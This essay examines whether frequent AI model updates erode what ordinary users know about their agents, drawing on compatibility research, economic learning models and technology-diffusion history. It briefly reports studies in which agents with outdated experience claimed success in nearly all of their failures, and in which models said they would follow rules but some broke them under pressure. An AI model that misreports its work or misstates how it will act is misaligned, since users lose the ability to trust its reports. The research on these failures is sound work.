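# Does the pace of AI releases keep ordinary users from directing agents safely?

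## What users need to know to direct an AI agent, and what an update changes

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Companies now sell agents by subscription to people with no training in AI or software, and they change the underlying models every few weeks or months. Whether these users can direct their agents safely depends on what they need to know and how much of that knowledge still applies after each change.

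Suppose someone lets an agent handle their email. In the first week they read every draft before it goes out. By the sixth they have learned that the agent sorts receipts and newsletters without trouble, writes decent replies to the dentist and the landlord, and makes mistakes when two threads concern the same meeting. So they let it archive and answer routine messages alone, but check anything with a date in it. Then the provider replaces the model, while the app's appearance and permissions stay the same. The new model may handle the meetings well, and it may also start agreeing to things with the landlord that the old one left alone. The user can't predict either change from six weeks with the old model.

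An *ordinary user*, like this one, uses an agent without training in AI or software and does not follow model releases. Over those six weeks, this user built up a *mental model*, a set of working beliefs about what the system will do and where it will fail. Those beliefs are an estimate of the agent's *error boundary*, the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. If the user trusts the agent with cases it gets wrong, bad emails go out, and if they distrust it on cases it gets right, they spend their evenings checking work that was fine.

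### The agents on sale

The email example is already possible. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to set ChatGPT to start a task whenever a new Gmail message arrives since 25 August 2026. On 29 September the company added "dots", always-on agents that keep working between conversations. The user gives the dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. Dots were at first limited to the more expensive plans, but OpenAI extended them to the $20-a-month Plus plan on 2 December, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives household examples. In one, a dot notices that a television bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

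*ChatGPT一夜抄完半个AI圈，现场演示频频翻车* (2026), a launch report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the fullest account of the controls. Users can allow each kind of action, forbid it, or require the dot to ask first. An automatic check reviews actions that alter an account or share information, and users have to change passwords themselves. They can choose from more than 4,000 apps to connect. When a dot does background research on its own initiative, it can read the connected apps but cannot send messages or edit anything.

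Meta's Muse was on the market before dots. 凤凰网 described both as capable agents that run around the clock and called Muse wildly popular; TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* treated dots as a direct challenge to Muse. Anthropic sells its agents inside the Claude apps. Claude in Chrome, which works in the user's browser, became generally available on 1 July 2026, according to the newsletter Claude Marketplaces (2026). Claude Marketplaces' *Fable 5 on all paid plans through July 19* (2026) reported that Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, reached the web and mobile phones the same month.

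### Four tasks

Directing any of these agents safely involves stating the goal, setting permissions, noticing errors, and stopping or undoing what has gone wrong. Each of these tasks requires different knowledge.

Users need to know how an agent fills gaps in their instructions before they can state a goal well. "Clear my inbox" could mean archive, delete or answer the messages. The user has to specify which if the agent guesses, but can be vague if it asks before deleting.

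To set permissions, a user needs to know which actions the agent can take, how much harm each could do, and what the terms in the settings menu cover. The default for ChatGPT's plugins is "Allow low-risk actions". Under that setting, some actions still trigger a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. OpenAI's example is emailing a running partner a training plan based on the user's health data. The user has to find out whether accepting a calendar invitation counts as low-risk.

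To notice errors, users must know what a right answer looks like, as they usually do for their own landlord. They must also know where the agent tends to make mistakes, because nobody checks everything. Roughly, an action is worth checking when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of an error, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *c* is the effort of checking (assuming that checking would catch the error). Most people have a fair idea of *L* and *c*, but their idea of *p* comes from experience with the agent.

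To stop an agent or undo its work, users need to know whether it is still running, how to halt it, and which actions are reversible. For example, they can restore an archived message but cannot take back a sent one. A dot has its own cloud computer, so closing the laptop will not stop it. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, can also pause a conversation when an agent seems to have misread its instructions. The user then has to decide whether to let it continue.

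Much of this knowledge still holds after an update. A sent email stays sent whichever model the agent runs on, and users still know their own affairs. But an update can make what they have learned about the agent's habits and the meaning of its settings out of date.

### What an update can change

Providers advertise an agent's abilities. On AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business workflows, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 31.4% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, and 51.4% for the new one. A user who had learned not to give the agent such work is now probably too cautious. But the totals do not show which tasks the new version handles better or worse. If the scores count tasks passed, the new version could in principle fail every task the old one passed, since it still fails 48.6% of all tasks. That is very unlikely, but it would not be surprising if it failed a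 few of them, and a user cannot tell which ones from the overall score.

Updates also change the errors an agent typically makes. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, early testers complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops, ended tasks too soon, and gave confusing replies (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, so these faults may not have lasted. Even so, an ordinary user may not notice when an agent stops early, because a half-sorted inbox can look much like a sorted one.

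People may well use an AI's tone to judge how far to trust its answers. In *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026), the Japanese edition of a 6 August announcement, OpenAI promised more focused answers, less formatting, and corrections where mere agreement would not help. A user who had learned to discount the old model's agreement would have to work out again how much weight to give it.

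When an agent gets new tools, the same instruction can lead it to do more than before. Since 25 August, ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out whole tasks, has been able to operate some websites that require a login. OpenAI suggests, for example, having it compare utilities for a new apartment and sign up for the right plan. A request that once produced a list of plans can now end in a contract, although ChatGPT asks for confirmation before consequential steps such as a payment.

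A company can change an agent's defaults without changing the model. On 14 September OpenAI made new connections to health data follow the user's general plugin setting, which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user has changed it. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70% of Health users already let ChatGPT use the data without asking each time. That is decent evidence of what most people prefer, but up to 30% of users did not allow this, and people like them who connect health data in future will have to find the setting themselves. Anthropic also changed defaults in Claude when it extended Claude's memory to Cowork (*Release notes*, 25 August). Memory is on by default for individual plans and off by default for organisations.

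Finally, the old version may disappear, and users who dislike the new one can then no longer go back. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant Update; ChatGPT Canvas Discontinued; o3 and GPT 4.5 Retiring* (2026) gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice before they lost o3 and 30 days' notice before they lost GPT-4.5. The best-known case is the removal of GPT-4o, which users protested.

### Who decides

Users make some changes themselves, such as picking a new model from a menu or connecting a second mailbox, and other changes happen without any action from them. The difference between the two can be slight. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes what happened when GPT-6 came to ordinary chat. People who had explicitly selected GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it, while those whose menu read "Latest" moved to GPT-6 because they had agreed in advance to a change they could not inspect.

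Free users had no choice of model, because their plan comes with one default. It is hard to establish which one, because OpenAI announced GPT-6 Luna for free users in its release notes for 7 October, starting the next day, but still lists GPT-5.6 Luna for them on its help page, which already covers GPT-6.2. An editor at The Decoder, a technology news site, thinks many people assume that "ChatGPT is ChatGPT" whatever they pay. No survey backs this impression, but if it is right, many users do not know that there are different versions.

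The model can even change in the middle of a job. A subscriber on OpenAI's $200 plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro drops automatically to GPT-5.6. In Claude Cowork, when a filter for cybersecurity or biology flags a request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over until the user starts a new chat. Anthropic promises in *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* to tell users when this happens, and acknowledges that the filter sometimes flags harmless requests.

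For ordinary users, the changes they don't choose matter most. A model menu gives real control to someone who knows what the model names mean, but ordinary users, by definition, have not been following AI releases.

### How often the models change

Anthropic's top generally available model is Claude Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026), Fable 5.1 on 1 September (Anthropic's release notes), and Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 family comes in several sizes, including Astra for the hardest work and Sol for everyday use. Its release dates up to October come from OpenAI's release notes, the 17 November date from Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026), and the 23 November date from a MacRumors news item.

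| Date (2026) | Release | Days since previous release in the family |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 84 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (selected organisations first) | |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in Work and Codex (the coding tool) | 19 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol, in Work and Codex | 7 |
| 7 October | GPT-6, in ordinary chat | 8 |
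| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra, in Work and Codex | 19 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, in Work and Codex | 22 |
| 23 November | GPT-6.2 Sol, in ordinary chat | 6 |

The GPT-6 releases came 13.5 days apart on average, but any one person encountered new models less often than that. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, TechSpot reported, and 75 days separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra. A Plus subscriber who used only ordinary chat, with the menu set to "Latest", got the revised GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August, GPT-6 on 7 October and GPT-6.2 Sol on 23 November, at intervals of 62 and 47 days. Many Claude users will not have used Fable at all, because Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. Someone who stayed with one product and used its default model got a new one roughly every seven to twelve weeks.

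Tools and settings change much faster. OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT have entries on 28 of the 61 days of September and October. Most of the entries matter little for safety (flashcards, new voices), but one was the changed health default, and a user would have had to read the notes to learn of it.

Whether seven weeks is long enough to learn a version depends on how often someone uses it. Suppose that checking a reply takes one minute and an unnoticed mistake wastes an hour. Checking then saves time on average whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in sixty. A standard rule of thumb is that after *n* trials without a mistake, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, so the user needs some 180 correct replies before it makes sense to stop checking. At ten replies a day that takes 18 days, which leaves about a month to use the version without checking.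 At one a day it takes half a year, and at this autumn's pace the provider will have replaced the model about three times by then. Nobody keeps such a tally, and people generalise from much less evidence. Still, the calculation suggests that frequent releases would do the most damage on rare tasks, such as refunds or contracts, where mistakes also tend to be more serious.

It also assumes that users start from nothing with every version, and opinions differ on this. One view is that frequent updates do undo what users have learned, so people keep trusting each new version out of habits they formed with the last. Another is that most people adopt new tools, and hand over serious work to them, so slowly that the pace of releases hardly affects them. A third is that safety should never have depended on what users know, and that providers should build agents whose limits and defaults protect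 even someone who has learned nothing about them.

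## The view that frequent updates undo what users have learned

A hospital doctor uses an AI system to predict which patients will be readmitted, and relies on it to decide who joins a costly support programme. The system is right 95% of the time, and over a year the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. Then the developer installs a new version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, keeps following the advice, and may now make the wrong decision for some of them.

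In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues gave this example to explain how a more accurate system can lead to worse decisions. If a fifth of the patients are elderly and the new version errs only on them, its advice about them is wrong one time in ten.

People who think frequent updates make agents unsafe for ordinary users believe the doctor's problem recurs every couple of months. If updates come faster than people relearn, users are always relying on what they know about an earlier version of the agent.

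### Compatible updates

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the same test to users' beliefs. Write h₁ for the old system, h₂ for the new one, and h(x) for what a system recommends in case x. A(x, u) is true when u is the right action in that case, and m(x) is true when the user trusts the system there. An update is *locally compatible* with the user's mental model if, for every x,

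m(x) and A(x, h₁(x)) together imply A(x, h₂(x)).

An update is locally compatible if the new system is right wherever the user trusted the old one and it was right. For example, a person might let an agent answer routine email but check anything with a date in it. An update is locally compatible for them if the agent still correctly answers all the routine email it used to answer correctly. The update can introduce new mistakes with dates and still be compatible, because the person checks those emails anyway.

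A provider with millions of users can't track what each of them trusts. Between them they probably trust the old system on nearly everything it does well, so an update that is safe for all of them has to meet a stricter condition. It is *globally compatible* if, for every x,

A(x, h₁(x)) implies A(x, h₂(x)).

This drops the user's beliefs from the definition: the new system must be right wherever the old one was. Few updates will manage that, so Bansal and colleagues also define a *compatibility score*, which measures how close an update comes:

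C = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version gets right).

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors, and a score of 0 means the new version fails in every case the old one got right.

Bansal and colleagues simulated updates for three kinds of prediction: whether a convict would reoffend, whether a hospital patient would die, and whether a borrower would fail to repay. They trained an old version on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, using two standard methods. The new version was more accurate every time, but its compatibility score ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version fails in 60% of the cases that the old one got right. These scores may be unusually low, because a jump from 200 examples to 5,000 is larger than most real updates. But the cause applies to standard training in general, which rewards right answers regardless of whether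 the previous version also gave them. The researchers also tried a method that penalises new errors.

### A game with an update in the middle

Whether new errors hurt users depends on how quickly users notice them. Bansal and colleagues tested this with an online game. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to sort boxes as defective or not with help from an AI called Marvin. In each round, a worker saw a box, such as a blue square, and Marvin's recommendation. The worker could accept it or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The game then showed the payoff.

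The researchers assigned the true answers at random, so nobody could get better at judging boxes. Workers could only learn where Marvin went wrong, for instance on boxes that were both blue and square.

The game lasted 150 rounds. Marvin started at 80% accuracy, and an update at round 75 raised it to 85%. For one group of workers, the update left the error boundary unchanged. For a second group, the update was compatible and shrank the boundary. If Marvin used to fail on blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For a third group, the update was incompatible, and Marvin failed on some boxes it used to get right. The researchers compared these three groups with workers whose Marvin never changed.

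Compatible updates improved the results. Workers who got the incompatible update did worse than those who got no update, even though their version of the AI, Marvin, was more accurate, because they had to relearn which cases it got wrong. Their results dropped after round 75 and took some time to settle.

### What outdated trust costs

The game's payoffs can be used to calculate how often such updates would be worth having. Accepting a right recommendation earned $0.04, accepting a wrong one cost $0.16, and computing earned nothing. Bansal and colleagues set the penalty high to imitate decisions with serious consequences. Accepting therefore pays only when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right. The original Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who accepted all its recommendations would earn nothing on average (0.80 × $0.04 = 0.20 × $0.16). Workers could make money only by learning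 for which boxes to reject Marvin's recommendations.

Suppose a worker has learned exactly where the 80% system fails. The worker accepts only the 80% of recommendations that are correct and earns an average of 0.80 × $0.04 = $0.032 a case. Then an update raises accuracy to 85%, but all the new version's errors fall in cases that the worker trusts. If the worker carries on as before, average earnings fall to 0.65 × $0.04 − 0.15 × $0.16 = $0.002 a case. Once the worker has learned where the new version fails, they rise to 0.85 × $0.04 = $0.034.

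| System and user | Accepts, right | Accepts, wrong | Does it themselves | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% system, user knows its errors | 80% | 0% | 20% | $0.032 |
| 85% system, user has not adjusted | 65% | 15% | 20% | $0.002 |
| 85% system, user has relearned | 85% | 0% | 15% | $0.034 |
| 85% system, newcomer accepts everything | 85% | 15% | 0% | $0.010 |

A newcomer who trusts the new version blindly earns five times as much as an experienced worker who has not adjusted to it, because the experienced worker still does by hand the cases that the new version handles perfectly.

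Let *R* be the number of cases it takes to relearn, and *T* the number of cases until the next update. The update pays for itself if

0.002*R* + 0.034(*T* − *R*) ≥ 0.032*T*,

which simplifies to *T* ≥ 16*R*. The worker loses $0.030 a case while relearning and then gains only $0.002 a case, so the time to the next update has to be at least 16 times the relearning time.

This autumn a default model lasted roughly seven to twelve weeks, so users would have had to relearn each one in three to five days for the update to pay off. On the earlier estimate, someone with ten routine email replies a day needs about 18 days. For that user, the update would pay off only if the next one were at least 288 days away. With seven weeks between updates, the user would gain an average of about $0.022 a case, compared with $0.032 without the update.

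This is a worst-case illustration, in which the user knew the old system perfectly, every new error falls where the user trusts the system, and partial relearning brings no benefit. The assumption about where the errors fall matters least. If the new error boundary were unrelated to the old one, about 12 of the 15 errors in every 100 cases would still fall where the user trusts the system, because the user trusts it in 80% of cases. The multiple would then be 13 instead of 16.

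The size of the improvement matters far more. If the update raised accuracy from 80% to 95%, and the remaining errors all fell on trusted cases, the multiple would be less than 3. The penalty for a wrong answer also matters. If it were $0.04 instead of $0.16, the original multiple of 16 would fall to 7. So the calculation is most worrying for small improvements in work where mistakes are expensive. A large improvement in a low-stakes task, such as sorting newsletters, is probably worth the disruption.

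### Language models also lose right answers

Bansal and colleagues studied small classifiers, but agents run on large language models, which also lose some right answers when they improve. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports how successive models did at judging how relevant a document is to a search. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite replaced version 3.1, it scored better overall but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the old version had got right. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0, the loss was 22.6%. These figures are one minus the compatibility scores, which were 0.943 and 0.774.

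At the box game's payoffs, a user who trusted the old version in exactly the cases it got right would earn $0.04 per trusted case. The Gemini update would cut this to just under $0.029 until the user adjusted. The Qwen update would turn it into a loss of about half a cent, and the user would do better to stop using the system. At these payoffs, any update that scores below 0.8 has this result.

Some of the lost answers may be noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two tries. To account for this, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked each of 900 test questions 50 times. They compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on knowledge, hard mathematics and following instructions. They counted a model as reliably worse on a question only if the change was statistically significant and the chance of a right answer had dropped by at least 20 percentage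 points. In the six comparisons where the average score rose, the newer model did reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, the net effect of doing reliably better on 11.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 8.3%.

These percentages are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still had room to improve or get worse, and left out popular ones that the models nearly always passed. Some of the losses also wouldn't bother a human reader. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on following instructions, but almost the whole gap disappeared when the scoring allowed small differences in format.

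On the other hand, their results suggest that relearning is harder than in the box game. Across all the comparisons, answers to a question got reliably worse in 202 cases. Someone who asked each question once per version would have seen the answer change from right to wrong in only 87 of those cases. They would have seen 175 such changes in total, about half of which did not reflect a reliable decline. Ordinary users are usually in this position, since they seldom repeat a task 50 times to see how often it fails.

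Users who are careful only with what the old version had difficulty with may still miss new errors after an update. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested a similar idea on six updates of small open models. They found that the old model's uncertainty only partly accounts for the new errors, and less so as tasks get harder. In one example, Qwen 2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. A user who had found the old model reliable on animal facts would have had little reason to check the new answer.

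### An economic model of lost skill

Economists have studied a more general version of the problem, in which people get better at using a technology and then must decide whether to switch to a better one. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, built the standard model of this choice. Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, restate the model and extend it to people who plan ahead.

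Technologies come in grades, numbered *n*. Someone using grade *n* makes a decision *z* and produces

q = γⁿ[1 − (y − z)²].

Here γ is greater than 1, so each grade is potentially more productive than the one below it. The ideal decision is *y*, the decision made is *z*, and output falls with the square of the distance between them. For someone using an agent, *z* could be how much detail to put into an instruction, or how closely to check the result.

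The ideal decision varies from one occasion to the next:

y = θₙ + w.

The constant θₙ is the best decision on average for that grade, and *w* is random variation with variance σ_w². The user doesn't know θₙ but learns about it from each use. If *x* is the variance of the user's belief about θₙ, expected output is

γⁿ(1 − x − σ_w²).

The user's uncertainty, *x*, is larger for a beginner than for an expert. Each use raises 1/*x* by the same amount, 1/σ_w², so the earliest uses reduce uncertainty the most.

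In an earlier paper, *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves* (1995), Jovanovic and Nyarko discussed why nobody can simply tell the user what θₙ is. They argued that a manual can explain some features of a technology, but others depend on the user's own materials and circumstances. A provider can likewise publish what an agent does in general, but not how it will handle a particular landlord. Jovanovic and Nyarko also noted that a farmer gets one lesson per harvest, so a new method can take years to learn. Someone who has an agent dispute a bill twice a year learns about as slowly.

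When the user moves up a grade, some of the old skill carries over:

θₙ₊₁ = √α · θₙ + ε.

The number α measures how closely the new technology is related to the old one, and ε is the part that is entirely new, with variance σ_ε². Switching therefore changes the user's uncertainty from *x* to α*x* + σ_ε². Even someone who knew the old technology perfectly starts the new one with uncertainty σ_ε². Users lose more skill when they make a larger jump, because each extra grade adds more that is new.

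Suppose each grade is 50% more productive than the last (γ = 1.5), with α = 0.5, σ_ε² = 0.25 and σ_w² = 0.3. An expert with uncertainty x = 0.02 produces 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68 on the current grade. Switching raises that uncertainty to 0.26, so the expert would produce 1.5 × (0.70 − 0.26) = 0.66 in the first period on the next grade. An expert who considers only the current period will therefore not switch.

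A less skilled user with x = 0.2 produces only 0.50 now. Switching raises this user's uncertainty to 0.35 but increases output to 1.5 × (0.70 − 0.35) = 0.525, so the user moves up. In the next period, moving up again produces more than staying, and output reaches 0.83. The expert, still on the old grade, can never produce more than 0.70. The less skilled user gets ahead because they have less skill to lose by switching. Jovanovic and Nyarko call this *overtaking*.

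In the version that Karp and Lee restate, people can move up only one grade at a time. For people who consider only the current period, three conditions must hold for overtaking to occur. Not much skill can carry over (αγ < 1), enough of the new technology must be unfamiliar (σ_ε² > (1 − σ_w²)(γ − 1)/γ), and the less skilled user must stay uncertain enough after each switch to keep finding the next one worthwhile. The numbers above meet all three.

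In this model, people choose when to switch, but users of a default AI model often can't. If the provider forces the expert in the example to switch, the expert produces 0.66 instead of 0.68 in the first period but 0.84 by the second, and so benefits from the update. Karp and Lee also prove that if people care enough about the future, overtaking never occurs, because experts choose to switch too.

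That counts against the view that frequent updates do harm, but it depends on each grade being 50% better. If the next grade were only 5% better and just as unfamiliar, the expert wouldn't produce more than on the old grade until the seventh period, and wouldn't make up the accumulated loss until the 24th. As in the box game, a big improvement can justify a lot of relearning, but a small one may not do so before the next update arrives.

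Constant switching also keeps people from becoming experts. With the original numbers, someone who moves up a grade every period settles at 0.37 of what the technology could produce with perfect decisions and no random variation. Someone who stayed on a single grade would approach 0.70. Output still grows because each grade is much better, but users keep making mistakes of the same relative size with increasingly powerful tools. In the model, the output lost to a mistake grows by 50% with each grade. Someone worried about productivity might accept this, but it is harder to accept if the mistakes involve contracts or medical records.

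Skill matters even more when a job requires several decisions. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) multiply the efficiencies of the decisions, so mistakes compound. If an update cuts a user's efficiency from 0.9 to 0.8 at each of the four tasks of directing an agent, a loss of about 11% per task, overall efficiency falls from 0.66 to 0.41, a loss of 38%.

It is less clear that larger leaps between AI models destroy more of users' knowledge. Xu and Wu also compared GPT-5.4 directly with GPT-5.6 Sol, skipping GPT-5.5. Performance got reliably worse on 5% of the mathematics questions over the whole leap, compared with 6% over the first step and 15% over the second. On the knowledge questions, the figures for the leap and both steps were between 4.4% and 5%. On following instructions, the leap was as bad as the worse of the two steps. Some changes cancelled out across the steps. Each of Jovanovic and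 Nyarko's grades builds on the one before, but successive language models don't seem to progress in such an orderly way.

### How agents differ

Workers in the box game saw the payoff after every decision, so the effects of an incompatible update showed within a few rounds. But an agent's user may see nothing wrong. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent schedules a meeting and enters the participants in a field called "attendees", as the calendar service requires. The service then renames the field "guests", but the agent uses "attendees" again for the next meeting. The service accepts the request and ignores the field, so it stores a meeting with no participants, and the agent tells the user that the meeting is scheduled.

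Xu, Yin and colleagues tested what happens when an agent's own experience goes out of date, using six models with small calendar, task-list and mail services. When the documentation left out what a value meant, agents with valid experience succeeded every time, those with no experience succeeded 63% of the time, and those whose experience predated a silent change succeeded 23% of the time. Even with complete documentation, the experienced agents failed on most tasks after a change, and they reported success in 347 of 348 failures.

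The study doesn't involve human users, so it can't show that people make the same mistake. It does show that the agent's own report, which is the user's best source of feedback, can be wrong just when something has changed. It also means that an agent can get worse while its model stays the same, because another company changed a tool the agent uses.

Asking the agent how it will behave may not help either. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three open models the same role, memories and rules, as a business might when replacing the model behind an agent. They asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then put it in a workplace scenario and pushed it to break the rules. All three said they would comply, so their answers would not have shown a user that some replacements changed how often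 the agent actually did. Other replacements made no measurable difference. The models came from different families, so the changes may be larger than those between two versions of one product.

There is also some evidence that people don't adjust unprompted. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept their trust in a system after an update had made it worse. This fits the payoff example's assumption that the user carries on as before, but doesn't show for how long. Users in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, by contrast, always know that they have switched and how uncertain they should now be. A user who doesn't notice the update stays as confident as an expert while knowing only as much as a beginner, which is worse than any case in the model.

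Other differences make agents safer than the game suggests. A worker in the game could only accept Marvin's answer or compute the right one. Someone directing an agent can ask it to explain a plan, correct it halfway, or read its draft before sending it. Checking a draft usually takes less effort than writing the email, so a user who suspects a change can be careful without much work. Much of what users know also survives an update, so in Jovanovic and Nyarko's terms α may be high and σ_ε² low, and an expert would then lose little by switching. Neither Jovanovic and Nyarko nor Bansal and colleagues measured this for agents.

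A more basic objection is that many users may never have learned their agent's error boundary. Marvin's failures followed a simple rule about visible features. Bansal and colleagues found that workers learned the boundary more easily when it involved fewer features and when the errors weren't random. But an agent's errors are partly random and depend on details that the user may never see. If nobody can learn where an agent fails, an update can't take that knowledge away, and the difficulty of supervising agents has little to do with the pace of releases.

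The view applies best to people who have used an agent enough to stop checking some of its work, and who were right to stop. They have the most useful knowledge to lose, and an incompatible update causes errors in the cases they no longer check. Someone who has given an agent three emails in a month has little to unlearn. At the payoffs of the box game, a person who accepts every recommendation without having learned anything earns $0.010 a case instead of $0 when accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, however incompatible the update is.

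## The view that slow adoption shields ordinary users

People who hold this view think that most people use agents too lightly to lose much when an update arrives. They expect this to last for years because, in their view, powerful technologies have always taken decades to become part of daily life. If they are right, the pace of releases hardly matters to anyone but a small group of enthusiasts.

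### Why electric motors took forty years

Economists call steam, electricity and computing *general-purpose technologies*. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg defined the term in *General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?* (1995). Such a technology finds uses across the economy, keeps improving, and makes it more rewarding to invent things that build on it. They called this last property *innovational complementarity*. Write *z* for the quality of the general technology, *T* for the quality of the methods that one industry has built around it, and V(z, T) for what the industry earns. Complementarity means that

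∂²V/∂z∂T > 0,

so an improvement in either one raises the return on improving the other. A better motor is worth a lot to a factory laid out for motors and much less to one laid out for steam.

Most of the benefit therefore has to wait for inventions and skills that the technology's maker does not supply. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also argued that each side invests less when it can't forecast what the other will do. This applies to agents, since someone who doubts that this month's lessons will hold next month has less reason to learn them. Frequent releases may therefore be one cause of slow adoption.

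*The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) describes how slowly American factories adopted the electric motor. The first central power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Manufacturing productivity did not jump until the 1920s, when electric motors supplied more than half of that power.

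In a steam-driven factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. When they switched to electricity, many owners at first kept the shafts and belts and only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings and engineers who knew how to design them, so an owner whose old plant still ran well had little reason to hurry.

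Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* why such a period can look like failure. A firm with 100 workers who each make one unit a day might take ten of them off production to redesign how the firm works. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although those ten people are building something valuable that the statistics leave out. When the redesign starts to raise output, measured productivity rises faster than true productivity, because the statistics count the returns but never counted the investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* corrects for this effect in computer hardware and software, and estimates that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level.

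So part of the dip is an accounting effect. The firm does lose the ten workers' production time, though, and it plans to do so only once. If a new version made some of the redesign obsolete every seven weeks, a few of them would never get back to production.

### From invention to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied this research to AI in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because inventing methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt them happen at different speeds. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank talk, gave each stage an example and its own speed limits:

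| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Models can do things that they can't do reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and worry about safety |
| Adaptation | Software made to order for each customer | Firms have to reorganise; laws and norms have to change |

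In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that AI's benefits and harms come after development, when people deploy it, and that the speed of development in the lab is therefore less worrying than it looks. They also distinguished deployment from *diffusion*. A company deploys a capability by making it available, which can happen overnight for hundreds of millions of people. Diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long, and for what.

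Their example of the difference comes from medicine. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

One reason for such caution may be that agents' capabilities have improved much faster than their reliability. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) reported measurements of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Part of reliability is consistency. An agent that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks is useful for those tasks, but if it has a 30% chance of failing at any task, its user can't learn which tasks to trust it with. Narayanan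 concluded that an agent can for now have only two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, work without supervision, or handle high-stakes jobs. People who act on this will keep contracts and medical records away from their agents even when new models are released.

### How many people chose a reasoning model

The best-known evidence for slow diffusion comes from ChatGPT. In September 2024 OpenAI began to offer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and do better on hard questions, but users mostly had to select them. On 10 August 2025, three days after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 7% of Plus subscribers and under 1% of free users had used a reasoning model on a given day before the launch (quoted in Willison, 2025).

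Narayanan and Kapoor cited this as under 1% of "users", which is right only for the free plan. The Plus figure is better evidence because Plus subscribers paid for access to stronger models, yet 93% of them didn't use a reasoning model on a given day. But a daily share can understate how many people use these models. If a different 7% had used one each day, 49% of subscribers would have done so over a week. The true weekly figure is probably well below that, since keen users come back, but it must be somewhat above 7%.

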